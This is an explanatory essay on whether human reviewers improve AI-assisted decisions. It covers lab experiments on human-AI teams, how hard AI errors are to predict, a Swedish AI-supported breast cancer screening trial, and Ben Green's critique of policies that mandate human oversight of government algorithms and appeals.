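Quinnipiac found that most Americans would want both AI and a human to read their scan, even if the AI had proved more accurate. In the experiments, though, a person who could overrule a better AI usually lowered accuracy. The order of reading also matters, because a radiologist who sees the AI's opinion before reading the scan may simply adopt it instead of forming an independent judgment that could differ.

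The losses occurred in tasks where people had to decide something, such as whether a product review was fake. Outcomes were significantly better in tasks that involved creating something, such as writing or drawing, but only about a tenth of the results came from such tasks. All the experiments predate the models of 2025 and 2026. AI now outperforms people at more tasks, so human reviewers may make results worse more often than before. But reviewers today can also ask a chatbot to explain its answers, which few participants could do.

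### Knowing where to look

Human reviewers are more useful when they know which cases to check. In *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) argue that organisations should care more about whether they can predict AI's mistakes than about its average accuracy. An employer that knows a system misreads handwritten forms can send those forms to a person. If it cannot predict where mistakes will occur, it must either have someone check everything, which removes most of the savings, or accept a risk it does not understand.

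They also point out that people's intuitions about where AI will fail are unreliable, because its abilities do not resemble a human's. Kelly and colleagues found that the types of question that were harder for people tended to be easier for models (a correlation of −0.64). People made the most mistakes in logical deduction, which models almost always got right. Counting objects was among the easiest tasks for people and among the hardest for models. A supervisor who checked the AI's logical deductions but not its counting would therefore miss the errors it is more likely to make.

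Success on similar cases is not a reliable guide either. When one of the 12 best models got any version of a question wrong, it usually answered the other three versions correctly every time. A reviewer who tests a system on a few typical applications may therefore conclude that it works and miss the one it gets wrong.

AI often gives no warning of a mistake. Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives in 39% of their wrong answers, Google's in 14% and OpenAI's in 7%. The researchers did not measure how often the models expressed doubt in correct answers, so it is unknown whether a reviewer could use doubt to spot mistakes.

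These results also give a reason to use human reviewers. Different models often made their mistakes on the same version of a question, and in one set 15 of the 18 models got the same version wrong. A second AI system might therefore repeat the first one's mistake. A person makes different mistakes and could quickly catch the miscounted mugs, provided that they look at the picture before accepting the answer.

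Behzad and colleagues tested whether information about an AI's weaknesses helps people use it well. They asked 272 Americans to guess whether people in census data earned more than $80,000 a year. Most participants received predictions from a model that was right 80% of the time, so it was wrong in eight of the 40 cases that counted towards a bonus. Some saw only the prediction, while others also learned the model's overall accuracy, how confident it was in each prediction or how often it was right about similar people.

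Participants who received any of this information made better decisions. The model's confidence scores and its accuracy on similar cases both helped people tell when to follow it, though accuracy on similar cases may have helped slightly more. But for half of the model's mistakes, the researchers made sure the information was misleadingly reassuring, as it sometimes is in practice.

The experiment made reviewing easier than it usually is at work, because participants learned after every guess whether they had been right. A loan officer who rejects an applicant never finds out whether that person would have repaid. Without such feedback, reviewers may take far longer to learn where an AI system goes wrong, or may never learn it.

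### Breast cancer screening

A Swedish breast cancer screening trial of about 106,000 women shows that people working with AI can do better than people without it in real medical care. For half of the women, two radiologists read each scan, as is standard in Sweden. For the other half, AI first estimated the risk of cancer in each scan. Most of those scans then went to one radiologist, and the riskiest went to two, who could also see what the AI had marked as suspicious.

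In a mammography trial, radiologists with AI found 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it, and caused no more false alarms (Gommers and colleagues, 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*). Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common with AI, though that difference could be due to chance. Earlier results from the trial showed that radiologists had 44% fewer scans to read with AI, according to ecancer (2026).

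This trial is stronger evidence than any of the laboratory experiments because it involved real patients and randomly assigned each woman to a method. Its result is consistent with the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, who also found that people usually do better with AI than without it. The trial had no group in which AI read the scans alone, so it cannot show how much the radiologists contributed.

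How the work was organised probably mattered. AI directed the radiologists' attention to the scans most likely to show cancer, but a person still looked at every scan, and the radiologists did not have to approve a long list of finished decisions. Dratsch and colleagues found that wrong suggestions can mislead radiologists, but a system that is seldom wrong can do more good than harm even if radiologists trust it somewhat too much.

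### Policies that depend on human oversight

Governments often require human oversight without evidence that it will work. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies. Some restrict fully automated decisions, while others require that officials keep their discretion or have "meaningful" input. Green argues that most people cannot do what these policies require, because they are poor at judging an algorithm's advice and deciding when to overrule it.

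Ineffective oversight can also make matters worse. An agency may adopt a flawed system for assessing parole because a judge will have the final say, and the public may accept it for the same reason. If the judge cannot recognise the system's mistakes, the requirement for review has reassured the agency and the public without doing much to prevent bad parole decisions.

Green proposes that an agency should first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision and show evidence that its planned form of oversight works, and that the public should be able to review both before the system goes into use. Under this approach, a city would test its caseworkers on files with known mistakes before promising residents that caseworkers will catch the system's mistakes. Testing would take time and money, but it would show how well the caseworkers find mistakes, which a city can't learn from a general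 rule about human oversight.

### Accountability and appeals

Supporters of human oversight can reply that accuracy is only part of its purpose. Some object to AI deciding at all, regardless of how many mistakes a reviewer catches. Others want a person who must explain a decision and answer for it. If a council wrongly stops a family's housing benefit, an official can apologise, restore the payments and change the procedure. If nobody does, a court can hold the council responsible.

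An appeal lets the applicant add new information, whereas a reviewer who routinely checks an AI system's decision usually has the same file the system had, and may be worse at interpreting it. The mortgage applicant whose income fell while she cared for her father can supply a letter from his doctor and proof that she has returned to work. This could lead to a better decision even if the reviewer is no better than the AI at assessing ordinary applications. The difference between appeals and checks also fits the loan experiment by Yurrita and colleagues, in which appeals made the procedure seem fairer but an employee's checks did not.

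However, the new information might help just as much if the AI system considered it. Unlike the system, a human reviewer can be held responsible and may be able to set aside a rule that produces an absurd result. An official without that authority would offer the applicant little more than the system does.

Green warns that oversight policies may also shift blame from the agencies and companies responsible for a system to the staff who operate it. A caseworker with two minutes for each file could take the blame for a mistake they had no realistic chance of finding, while the managers who bought the system and set the workload avoid blame.

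An office can check whether its oversight serves these purposes, though it needs different measures from those used to test AI. It could record how long appeals take, how many succeed and whether people who don't appeal knew that they could. It could also count how often reviewers overrule the system. If reviewers never overrule it in a year, either the system has made almost no mistakes or the reviewers have stopped looking for them.
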